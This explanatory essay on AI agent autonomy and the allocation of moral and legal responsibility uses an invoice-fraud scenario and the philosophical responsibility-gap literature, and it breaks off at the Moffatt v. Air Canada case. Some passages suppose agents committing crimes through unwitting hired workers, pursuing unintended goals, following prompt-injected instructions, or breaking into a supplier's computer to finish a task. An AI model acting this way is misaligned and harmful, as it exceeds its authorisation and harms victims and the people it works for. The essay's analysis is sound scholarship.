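# Should Responsibility Shift as AI Systems Become More Autonomous?

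## What responsibility and autonomy mean in this question

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions, such as running code, sending emails or moving money, as well as to produce text. Some agents wait for a person to approve each step, while others work for minutes or hours before a person looks at the results. When an agent harms somebody while working on its own, many people feel that whoever started it is less responsible than if they had directed every step. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether that feeling is right, and part of the disagreement is about words. "Responsible" can describe several relations between a person and a harm, and "autonomous" has at least four meanings.

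### One invoice, three arrangements

Suppose a company keeps the books for smaller firms and pays their bills from their accounts. It uses an AI agent to read invoices, match them to orders and make the payments. A fraudster sends an invoice for $100,000 that looks like a regular supplier's, the agent pays it from a client's account, and the fraudster disappears with the money. The fraudster clearly did wrong, but it is harder to say who else bears some responsibility.

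The company could have set up the same agent in three ways, and the invoice and the loss would be the same in each. Under the approval arrangement, a clerk must approve each payment before it goes out. Under the monitoring arrangement, payments go out without approval, but a clerk watches them on a screen and can interrupt. Under the overnight arrangement, the agent runs while the office is empty and chooses its own steps, such as which records to check and whether to write to the supplier before paying.

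Approval and monitoring are both common, at least among programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. As users gained experience, they gradually shifted from approving each step towards monitoring, though most sessions still involved some manual approval.

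Four parties matter in the invoice case. The maker is the firm that designed or trained the agent, the bookkeeping company is the deployer, and the clerk is the user. "Operator" means whichever of them is running the system when the harm occurs. Responsibility is hard to divide between deployer and user. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agents that went wrong, left open whether the owner, the person who triggered the agent or the organisation that deployed it should answer for the damage. The client is the victim, who bears any loss that nobody else covers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, explains that when people assign a share of the fault to the AI system itself, either the deployer or the user pays more, or the victim receives less.

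### Five kinds of responsibility

*Responsibility*, an encyclopedia article on Anglo-American thought, retells a 1968 story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a sea captain who lost his ship. The captain insisted that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for negligent conduct, a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he was morally responsible for many deaths. Hart deliberately used the word in several senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his categories to AI systems, and *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives a partly different list. Together, the two papers cover five kinds of responsibility that bear on the invoice: causing the harm, deserving blame for it, owing an explanation, owing compensation, and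 having a duty to prevent it from happening again.

Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By this broad test, the fraudster, the maker, the company and the agent all helped to cause the loss, as did any clerk who approved the payment.

Blame requires more than causing harm. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann describe a laboratory scientist who is carrying a tube of poison when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. If she had dropped the tube deliberately to kill them, her causal role would have been much the same, but she would have deserved condemnation, which she doesn't for the accident.

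A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a duty to give others one's reasons, which a doctor may be unable to fulfil if she relies on a diagnostic system whose workings she can't understand. Public bodies owe citizens a version of this duty. In Porter and colleagues' slightly different account, the author of an outcome must be ready to justify what they did, and blame is fitting only if they also fell short of a moral duty or a reasonable standard of care. So the client can fairly ask why $100,000 left its account even if the company took every sensible precaution.

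A party can owe compensation without being to blame. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employer was careful. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, points out that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The party that is punished can also differ from the one that pays. After a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver received a criminal sentence for endangerment, as Porter and colleagues recount. Prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim out of court.

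The remaining kind, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility, is forward-looking. It includes the duty of designers and users to keep a system from harming people, and it can increase even when people are less to blame. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that because nobody can predict exactly what an autonomous system will do, its developers must think harder about possible bad effects than other engineers do. In the bookkeeping company, whoever controls the agent's settings has a duty to review them the next morning, even if no one did anything wrong the night before.

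### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame only if she meets two conditions. The control condition is that she acted freely and could have influenced or prevented the outcome. The knowledge condition is that she knew, or should have known, what might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. She caused the explosion, but if she had no reason to expect it, her blameworthiness is in doubt.

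Whether ignorance excuses someone can depend on whether they should have known. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a gym employee called John who presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's mistake seems to excuse him. But suppose a sign above the button warned that it started the treadmill, and John never read it. Most philosophers think that such culpable ignorance does not excuse, or at least not completely. Blame for the injury then traces back to his earlier failure to find out what the button did.

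They disagree about how much a person must be able to foresee. On a strict view, John would have to believe that Mary might break her arm, while on a looser one he need only believe that somebody might get hurt. In the invoice case, nobody at the company could have foreseen this particular forgery, but anyone who has worked in accounts could have foreseen that fraudulent invoices would arrive sooner or later and that the agent might pay one. The looser view seems better suited to people who set up systems to handle thousands of cases, since they hardly ever know the details of any single case in advance. If that is right, "nobody could have predicted it" is a weaker excuse for the company than it sounds.

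### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Legal liability has its own conditions, which overlap with the moral ones only in part.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a victim must show that the other party owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the harm. The harm must also have been foreseeable, and an AI system's autonomy bears directly on this requirement. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence is hard to apply to users of AI agents because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, not all of which the user could foresee. It makes an exception for steps that the task plainly involves, and expects negligence claims against users to become more relevant as the dangers of agents become common knowledge. The bookkeeping agent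 is meant to pay invoices, so foreseeability is less of an obstacle here than if the agent had, for example, defamed the supplier.

*Introduction to Tort Law*, a textbook chapter, explains that under strict liability, a party can be liable for harm its activity caused even if it took precautions.

Product liability is the body of law that makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products. It is often strict, but product liability and strict liability are not the same thing. In a typical American case, according to the textbook chapter *Products Liability*, the victim argues breach of warranty and negligence as well as strict liability. *Product Liability*, a chapter that uses ladder accidents as its example, explains that liability is strict because some products will injure people however careful the manufacturer is, and those people should have some way to claim compensation.

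The bookkeeping client might get little help from it. According to a Law Gazette article on a legal statement about AI harms, strict liability under the UK's Consumer Protection Act does not apply to pure software. Product liability statutes also tend to cover injury and damage to property, and a client whose money has gone to a fraudster has suffered neither. The client's best claim is probably against the company under their contract. The company may have promised there to pay only genuine suppliers, and such a promise can bind it regardless of who was at the screen.

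Criminal law differs again because many offences require actual knowledge or intent. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* describes an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A company lets an AI system send messages to investors without an employee checking them, and some are false. Because no employee knew about the false statements, a crime that requires such knowledge is difficult to establish.

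### Granted, capability and apparent autonomy

The three invoice arrangements differ in granted autonomy, which is how far a system is allowed to act without human approval or intervention, but not in capability autonomy, which is how much it could do without human help if people allowed it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a simple agent with access to only a calculator run unsupervised.

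There is some evidence that the autonomy people grant AI systems differs from the autonomy those systems can handle. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump with each release. Anthropic concluded that people were granting the models more latitude, and that the models could have handled still more. The data come from a single product, and running time is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes sooner.

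The definition of granted autonomy includes the words "in fact" because a person may control an agent only on paper. A clerk who has to approve 400 payments a day may click through them without reading, which leaves the agent close to running alone. The essay on autonomy levels lists this rubber-stamping among the open problems for agents that ask for approval.

Apparent autonomy is how autonomous a system looks to courts, customers or the public. The maker might advertise the bookkeeping agent as a fully independent accountant even though a clerk approves everything it does. Or a company might tell clients that a human reviews each payment when the review is only a formality. Neither description changes who could have stopped the $100,000.

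Philosophers use "autonomy" in another sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as governing oneself. Accounts of it commonly require competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the person acts on desires and values that are in some sense her own. For Kant it meant imposing the moral law on oneself. Granted autonomy, by contrast, is a setting that the company can change in a minute. Switching its agent from needing approval to running overnight does not give the agent values of its own. Because some philosophers tie autonomy in their sense to moral and legal responsibility, the shared word can mislead people into thinking that an agent with granted autonomy answers for itself, as an adult would.

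### Why the clerk seems to answer for less

Intuitively, the clerk and the company have less to answer for when she monitors payments than when she approves them, and less still when the agent pays overnight. This is persuasive for the clerk. If she approved the payment, she had the invoice in front of her and could have refused it. If she was monitoring, she may have had a few seconds to pick it out from dozens of others. (Porter and colleagues consider it unfeasible to demand that a person safely take over an autonomous vehicle in under ten seconds, and a fast-moving payment screen could be just as bad.) If the agent paid at three in the morning, she was asleep, didn't know about the invoice and couldn't stop it. Her control and knowledge decrease from one arrangement to the next, and so does her blame. The exception is the clerk who rubber-stamps 400 payments a day, who may know no more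 about the forged invoice than a clerk who was asleep.

The case is weaker for the company. It lost control of the individual payment, but it still controlled whether the agent ran overnight, how large a payment the agent could make, and whether anyone tested it on forged invoices first. A company that never ran such a test looks rather like John under the unread sign.

The intuition is plausible, then, because of blame, mainly the blame of a particular person at the moment of payment. It partly extends to negligence, because foreseeability matters there too, but not to the other kinds of responsibility. The client has lost $100,000 under every arrangement and needs the same compensation. The company still owes the client an explanation, which will be harder to give if no one was watching, and the duty to prevent a repeat is, if anything, greater when an agent runs unattended.

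If the clerk was asleep, the company had tested the agent carefully, and the maker could not have anticipated the error, then each has a decent excuse, and there may still be no one to blame except a fraudster nobody can find. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) describes such a gap, in the traditional sense, as a case in which no one is responsible for harm that an artificial agent causes.

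## The view that responsibility leaves humans and falls on no one

The term "responsibility gap" goes back to Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, in which he argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what learning machines do. Before learning machines, he thought, people had a workable rule that whoever controls a machine is responsible for what it does. An operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing how the machine behaves in normal use. A candle needs no written manual because everyone knows how candles burn. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

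Matthias argued that this rule fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has picked up in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
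3. It is therefore unfair to hold the maker or the operator responsible for that behaviour.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible either.
5. So no one is responsible.

Matthias largely takes the fourth step for granted and spends most of his paper on the second. In an ordinary program, somebody wrote every line and can find and correct a mistake. In a neural network, the knowledge is spread across many numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so engineers can only test the network and watch what it does. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces their control further. Such a system has to make some mistakes to learn, and if it keeps learning after deployment, it will make some of them in real use. A human supervisor cannot always help, because some machines work too fast for people to follow or have information that their supervisors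 lack.

He gives four examples. A Mars rover photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and uses these records to assess new terrain. It then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. A lift in an office tower adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. A robotic pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. The fourth example, a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, fits the argument less well. Its designers knew that it would raise false alarms and preferred them to missed cancers, so a healthy patient who gets a frightening diagnosis is harmed by a choice the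 designers made in advance.

Matthias argues that society can either give up such machines or accept that they will do harm for which no one is responsible. He considers the first option unrealistic because simpler programs cannot manage tasks such as traffic control or planetary exploration. He therefore concludes that morality and the law must address this gap in responsibility.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so his conclusion is broader than his argument supports. His first premise is plausible for blame but false for strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness.

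### Programmer, commander and machine

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

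He considers the programmers first. If they were negligent, it is fair to blame them. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sent it into battle accepted that risk. And the more the weapon learns from experience, the less the programmers determine its choices, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

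The commanding officer is a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and he answers for the people they kill. Sparrow allows that an officer may also be responsible for deaths caused by a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer would be answering for decisions he did not control, and Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair at some point.

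The last candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires the capacity to suffer. The suffering would have to matter to us enough that if we punished the wrong machine, we would feel we had seriously wronged it. No weapon that existed or was planned at the time came close to meeting these conditions.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children understand too little of what they are doing to deserve punishment. He expects the same to be true of autonomous weapons for the foreseeable future. He also holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

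The artillery comparison creates a difficulty for Matthias, who treats unpredictability as enough to excuse the people behind a machine. Sparrow accepts that an officer can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can fully predict, and he excuses the officer only if the weapon chooses in some fuller sense. He admits that this sense "must remain somewhat mysterious", and he says that the autonomous weapons of his day raised no new problem of this kind. His argument is therefore about possible future machines, and it applies to a present-day system only if that system chooses in this fuller sense.

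### Four gaps with different causes

Even if the argument works, it may not apply to every kind of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame. The other three are gaps in moral accountability (people explaining their decisions to each other), public accountability (public bodies explaining theirs to citizens) and active responsibility (designers and users preventing harm).

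Learning machines contribute to some of these gaps, but they are not the only cause. Blame can disappear in any large organisation where many people each contribute a little to a bad result, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Public accountability can suffer when an agency automates its decisions, even if the program is entirely predictable, because discretion moves from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite contractors in some US states who could not or would not explain mistakes in the systems that allocated welfare benefits.

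The gaps have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A victim can receive money from a compensation scheme without learning what happened. Software that explains its decisions may help investigators afterwards, even if no one could have predicted them.

The active responsibility gap is also different in kind. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products make life more comfortable and that their effect on people's privacy is not her concern. Her failure to see her duty is a serious problem, but she still has that duty, so the example doesn't support the view that responsibility falls on no one.

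### Controlling a risk

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Johannes Himmelreich, 2019) replies to the gap argument by asking what a commander has to control. In its main example, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for such targets. Himmelreich says that a person controls whether an outcome occurs if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none of them if she did not.

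By this definition, the commander did not control the bombing, because the same order might not have led to one if the light had been better or the soldiers had stood somewhere else. But she did control the risk of a wrongful bombing, since that risk existed only if she sent the drone. Himmelreich limits this claim to commanders who have a real choice about whether to send it. He argues that this control is enough to partly ground her responsibility, much as an officer can be responsible for what her soldiers do.

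Matthias had anticipated something like this reply. He wrote that we might know that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but errors could still occur, so we could not use this figure to determine who is responsible for one. In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) make a related objection to the idea that users accept responsibility when they knowingly take a risk on a machine. They point out that a traveller who knows she might be mugged on holiday is not responsible if it happens.

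A careful driver is more like the commander than the traveller is, because the traveller puts only herself at risk, while the driver and the commander both endanger other people. The driver knows that driving is dangerous and could have stayed at home, but few people would blame her if a child ran in front of her car and she had no time to brake. Controlling a risk seems to make someone blameworthy only if she was wrong to take it or managed it badly.

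Himmelreich can accept this. He uses "responsible" broadly and says it may sometimes mean only that a person must explain what she did and perhaps apologise. His reply therefore works well against the claim that no one has to answer for the bombing, but it allows that no one deserves blame, provided that sending the drone was reasonable.

Some philosophers would question the control premise more fundamentally. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, by Oimann and Tollon, connects the dispute to an older one about whether we should hold people responsible because they are responsible, or whether they are responsible because of how we hold each other to account. On the first view, control is a fact about a person, and public anger cannot make up for its absence. On the second, which comes from the philosopher Peter Strawson, our practices determine what responsibility requires, and they can change.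 Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors and found none who held the second view and believed in responsibility gaps.

So anyone who accepts Matthias's first premise has probably taken a side already. Strawson's side also has difficulties. Toddlers would not become responsible for their actions just because most people began to blame them, so defenders of the view have to add that blame must also be fitting. That raises the question of whether blame can be fitting when the person had no control.

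### When a gap would occur

If blame depends on whether a risk was reasonable, responsibility gaps should be much rarer than Matthias suggests. Peter Königs (2022) turns this point into the first of two challenges in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. He counts something as a responsibility gap only if a system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible for what the system did, and he asks people who believe in such gaps to say when they occur.

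Königs gives the example of an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle. She cannot predict how it will behave and makes no effort to find or reduce the dangers, but she deploys it anyway, and it injures some bystanders. She is plainly to blame, and would be even more to blame if she had known that the danger was high or had wanted to hurt someone. Responsibility gaps can therefore arise only when everyone involved took due care. But careful people are usually blameless when an ordinary machine causes harm, too. Königs asks what behaviour would deserve blame with an ordinary machine but not with an autonomous one, and says that no one has given an example.

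Matthias's own paper makes this challenge harder to meet, because it suggests that harm for which no one is responsible is not new. Before he discusses learning machines, he describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle from Earth by remote control. In a sandstorm, and with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that no one is responsible and that society bears the cost.

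I think the best answer available to defenders of the gap is to compare the machine with the person it replaced.

Himmelreich's definition of a gap allows for this. A gap exists when a system that can act but cannot bear responsibility does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. A flood or the loss of a remote-controlled rover does not meet this test, but a drone's bombing of surrendering soldiers might. Königs objects that whether the human would have been responsible depends on the details one imagines. That is true, but in a real case many of the details are known.

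Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer defenders another answer. They discuss the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges, which society accepts will sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that whether anyone can set similar standards of care for AI is the question in dispute. They also doubt that engineers alone should decide how safe is safe enough. This is a good reason to work out better standards but a weaker reason to believe in responsibility gaps, because there can be a right answer about whether a company was careful enough even when people are uncertain what it is.

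### Whether a gap would matter

Königs's second challenge is to explain why gaps would be bad. A common worry is that people who cannot be blamed will stop being careful. Königs replies that gaps protect only those who were careful, so a careless company still faces blame, compensation claims and punishment.

Königs also rejects Sparrow's claim that we treat our enemies in war like vermin if nobody can answer for killing them. He argues that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons if they turn out to be more accurate. He adds that armies can show respect in other ways, such as by putting up monuments to the dead.

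Defenders have a reasonable reply on both points. The incentive argument works only if we can tell careful companies from careless ones. If no one can reconstruct why a system acted as it did, a careless company may pass for a careful one and escape blame it deserves. As for respect, Sparrow says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and a monument does not give them that information. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people who cannot find a proper target for their anger may look for a scapegoat. They also worry that victims may go without compensation, but this is less persuasive as an argument about blame because, as Königs points out, it may be just to make a blameless party pay.

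Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that responsibility gaps arise but denies that they make things worse. Gogoshin argues that blame and punishment already do a good deal of harm, and that there are better ways to encourage responsible behaviour. This won't reassure readers who think that wrongdoers deserve blame, but it gives them reason to explain what would be lost without it.

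John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and a person can satisfy one only by sacrificing the other. For example, a doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. Whichever she chooses, she may feel she has wronged the other, and Danaher thinks such feelings reflect something real. People cope by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by passing the decision to somebody else, or by making it and living with the consequences. He argues that passing the decision to a machine can spare people some of the psychological and moral burden, but only if they accept that sometimes no one can be held responsible.

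Danaher claims only that this is sometimes a good trade, and he concedes that some machines make tragic choices worse. One objection is that someone must still choose the machine or write the rule it follows, so the burden may pass from the doctor to a designer. The doctor's relief may also harm the patient's family, who have lost the person they could have asked for an explanation. This dispute is about whether responsibility gaps can be good, not whether they exist. It also has little bearing on the bookkeeping company, which faced no tragic choice because nobody's legitimate interests required it to pay a forged invoice.

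### Agents built on language models

Matthias and Sparrow made the gap argument long before language models could carry out tasks for people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies it to agents that can, particularly those that hire people. A platform called RentAHuman already lets AI agents advertise physical jobs. In the paper's hypothetical case, a user asks an agent for something legal, and the agent commits a crime to achieve it by hiring workers who don't know what they are part of. The user and the workers lack criminal intent, and the agent legally cannot have any.

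The reasoning is largely Matthias's. Developers cannot predict what the agent will do, users cannot either, and the agent is not a legal person, so there may be no one to hold responsible. The paper adds new reasons to accept the second premise. An agent may state things that are false, pursue a goal its user did not intend, or follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in the text it reads (prompt injection). Its behaviour may also result from a combination of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the tools it calls and the other agents it deals with. None of these causes requires the agent to learn while in use, so the argument now applies to systems that Matthias's version would not have covered.

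The paper gives no new support for the first premise. It says that nobody has complete control over an agent, but Matthias required only enough control, and no employer has complete control over an employee. Prompt injection also has a culprit, the outsider who hid the instructions. The paper proposes to close the gap partly by making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. A legislature can close a gap in criminal law that way, but it cannot make a blameless person deserve blame.

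### The overnight payment

In the overnight arrangement, the agent pays $100,000 to a fraudster while the office is empty. The fraudster is to blame for the fraud, and the gap argument concerns whether anyone else is to blame for the agent's failure to stop it. The fourth premise is easy to accept here, since few people would want to punish the agent. The second premise is true of this particular payment, which nobody at the company or the maker could have predicted. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise, and on what exactly a person must control.

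If responsibility requires control over the particular payment, the company has an excuse, but that standard is too generous. It would also excuse a firm whenever an employee paid a forged invoice while the manager was away, however badly the firm had trained him. If control over the risk is enough, the company had plenty of it through the agent's settings. Autonomy alone then excuses nobody, and the company has to show that it handled the risk reasonably.

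Suppose the company tested the agent on forged invoices and set a sensible limit, and the agent still paid one. If the forgery would have fooled any careful clerk, the agent's autonomy made no difference, and this is an ordinary case of fraud. But if a careful clerk would have noticed that the supplier's bank details had changed and phoned to check, a clerk who paid without checking would have been to blame, while nobody is to blame when the agent does the same. This is a real gap in Himmelreich's sense, though a narrow one. After the first such payment, the company knows that the agent overlooks changed bank details, and if it lets the agent carry on as before, it will be to blame for the next one.

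## The view that responsibility stays with the people behind the system

Some people think that giving a system autonomy moves human control earlier but doesn't remove it, so the people who built the system or chose to run it remain responsible for what it does. If a company knows that its agent overlooks changed bank details and lets it run for another night, the company is responsible for the next bad payment. On this view, the company is also responsible for the first bad payment, which happened before it knew about the problem.

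### Tracing harm back to the decision to deploy

The argument starts before anything has gone wrong, when a manager at the bookkeeping company decides to let the agent pay invoices overnight. Her decision meets the control condition because she has time to think and is free to refuse. It meets the knowledge condition because she knows, or could easily find out, that such agents sometimes make mistakes that nobody can predict individually. This unpredictability counts against her because she knew about it when she decided, whereas Matthias treated it as a reason to excuse people like her.

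Philosophers call the next step tracing. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may have been unable to brake in time. He is still to blame, because he could have stayed sober or left the car at home, and he knew what alcohol does to driving. His responsibility for the crash traces back to that earlier choice. In the same way, responsibility for what the agent did unwatched at three in the morning traces back to the manager's decision that no one needed to watch it.

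Defenders of this view end by comparing AI systems with employees. Firms hire people to use their judgement and can't predict every decision those people will make. If a salesman misleads a customer, his employer can't escape the customer's claim by pointing out that the salesman chose his own words. Defenders see no reason why a firm should escape such a claim because software made the choice.

### Limits of the employer analogy

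The comparison between AI systems and employees supports this view less than it may seem to. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, and software can't commit one because it has no legal duties. A court would have to extend the rule, perhaps by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable. And because the rule applies even to careful employers, being liable under it doesn't show that a firm deserves blame.

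Employers are also usually liable only for wrongs closely connected with the job. A courier firm pays if its driver runs somebody over on a delivery, but not if he robs a shop on his day off. An agent that breaks into another firm's computers falls somewhere in between if nobody asked for the break-in but the agent did it to finish an assigned task.

Dogs may be a better comparison, because a dog can't share liability with its owner. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard that draws on medieval English animal law. They classify AI systems by how dangerous the systems are and whether someone can answer for them. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, is a Pomeranian. Nobody at City Hall wrote that answer, but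 the city is responsible for correcting it and compensating anyone it harmed. A system that ranks emergency patients is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. Open-source models that thousands of developers have copied and modified are foxes. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are wolves, and regulators might struggle to hold anyone accountable for them under existing law. The view that responsibility stays with people therefore works best when a system has an identifiable owner.

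### When nobody could have foreseen the harm

Tracing fails if the person was just as ignorant at the earlier moment. If there had been no sign above John's treadmill button and no reason to look for one, he would have been innocent at that moment too.

The bookkeeping company could easily foresee that its agent might pay a forged invoice. But suppose the agent couldn't confirm an order and broke into the supplier's computer to look for it. A few years ago, a small firm would have had no reason to expect this from software that reads invoices, and it would be unfair to blame the firm for not guarding against it.

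A reasonable test for tracing harm back to the firm is whether a sensible person in its position would have taken precautions against that type of harm. Defenders of tracing could argue that it is enough for the firm to have known the agent might do *something* harmful, but this makes tracing too easy, since anyone who sells a kitchen knife knows as much. Under the more reasonable test, an AI laboratory that trains models to find security flaws is more responsible for a break-in than a bookkeeper is, and both are more responsible once such break-ins have been in the news.

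Even when the harm was foreseeable, tracing it back to an earlier decision establishes fault only if that decision was itself faulty, and a careful company may have done nothing wrong. Tracing also cannot establish an intention that no one had, so the drunk driver was reckless but did not murder the cyclist.

On the other hand, deployment is rarely a single decision. A company that runs an agent every night can decide each day whether to keep running it, based on what it has learned since launch. A harm that nobody could have foreseen at launch may be foreseeable two months later, so ignorance at launch doesn't excuse the company indefinitely.

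### Kiener on answering without fault

Tracing does not resolve cases in which everyone was careful and nobody could have foreseen the harm. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has proposed two ways to find someone responsible in such cases, at least in the sense of owing the victim an answer.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener revisits his earlier proposal that people can make themselves responsible for harm an AI system caused by declaring that they take responsibility. He compares this to promising, which also creates an obligation through words alone. An engineer who takes responsibility after an accident gives the victims a right to demand an explanation from her, and perhaps an apology. Kiener restricts this power to people who helped to develop or use the system, since an offer from a stranger could be insulting. He also thinks that people can take on only a duty to answer, not blame,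 because blame requires fault and a declaration doesn't create any.

One difficulty is that nobody may volunteer, so Kiener suggests that institutions could make taking responsibility a condition of holding certain positions. Another objection is that responsibility can't be created out of nothing. Kiener later responds that some responsibility was there all along.

Kiener relies on a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would find the driver callous if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the parents an answer, even if he can only tell them that he did his best and failed. More generally, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Kiener calls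 this strict moral answerability. It is strict because it doesn't require fault, but it differs from strict liability because the driver can still avoid blame by showing that he took care.

Applied to AI, this principle makes many people answerable. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Carol and Dan each contributed to the crash and had a duty to guard against it, so both must answer for it. So must any testers, compliance officers, interface designers and safety consultants who also contributed. Kiener denies that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people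 share it, so he thinks AI brings "responsibility abundance" rather than a responsibility gap.

When many people are answerable for a harm, victims can't realistically call them all to account, and Kiener thinks that picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Carol was already answerable, but if she steps forward to take responsibility, the victims can direct their questions to her without treating her unfairly.

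Some philosophers reject the principle. David Shoemaker, whom Kiener discusses, denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. Those who believe in responsibility gaps can accept everything Kiener says about answering and still hold that nobody is to blame. Kiener asks why anyone would need blame if there were a fair practice of making people answer, though he allows blame if their answers reveal fault.

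The choice of whom to question is probably less arbitrary than Kiener suggests. The bookkeeping company chose the agent's settings, earned money from its work and has the records. Kiener himself accepts that it may be right to approach people with more responsibility first. The client can fairly start with the company, which can then question the maker. However, the duty to answer in Kiener's account doesn't include a duty to pay the $100,000.

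### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian small-claims case shows how this view works in law. In 2022, Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the claim because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. It argued that Moffatt should have followed a link in the chatbot's answer to the correct policy. In February 2024, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt.

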